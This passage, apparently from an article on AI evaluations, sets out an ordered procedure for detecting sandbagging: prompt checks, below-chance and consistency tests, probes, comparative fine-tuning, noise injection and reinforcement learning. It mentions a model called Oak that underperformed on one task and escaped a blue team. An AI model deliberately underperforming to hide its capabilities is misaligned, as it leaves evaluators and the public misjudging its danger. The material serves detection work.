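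If the evaluator only needs to know how dangerous a model could be, it makes sense to train the model early in the evaluation, because the reason for its earlier low score doesn't matter. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks they are testing.

Finding out whether the model was sandbagging takes more steps. Better prompts and the checks for below-chance and inconsistent answers can come first because they take little effort. Probes should come next, before any training changes the model, and their results should be compared with results from a large and varied set of ordinary conversations. The evaluator can then train a copy of the model on one demonstration and give an honest model of similar ability the same training. If the suspected model gains 40 points and the honest model gains 10, ordinary learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference.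 Noise injection is worth trying when nobody can write a good demonstration, and reinforcement learning can come last because it changes the model most.

Each important task needs its own demonstration, since a model like Oak may underperform on only one task. The blue team never reached the one task that would have exposed Oak, so an evaluator with limited time should start with the tasks where underestimating a model's ability would do the most harm.
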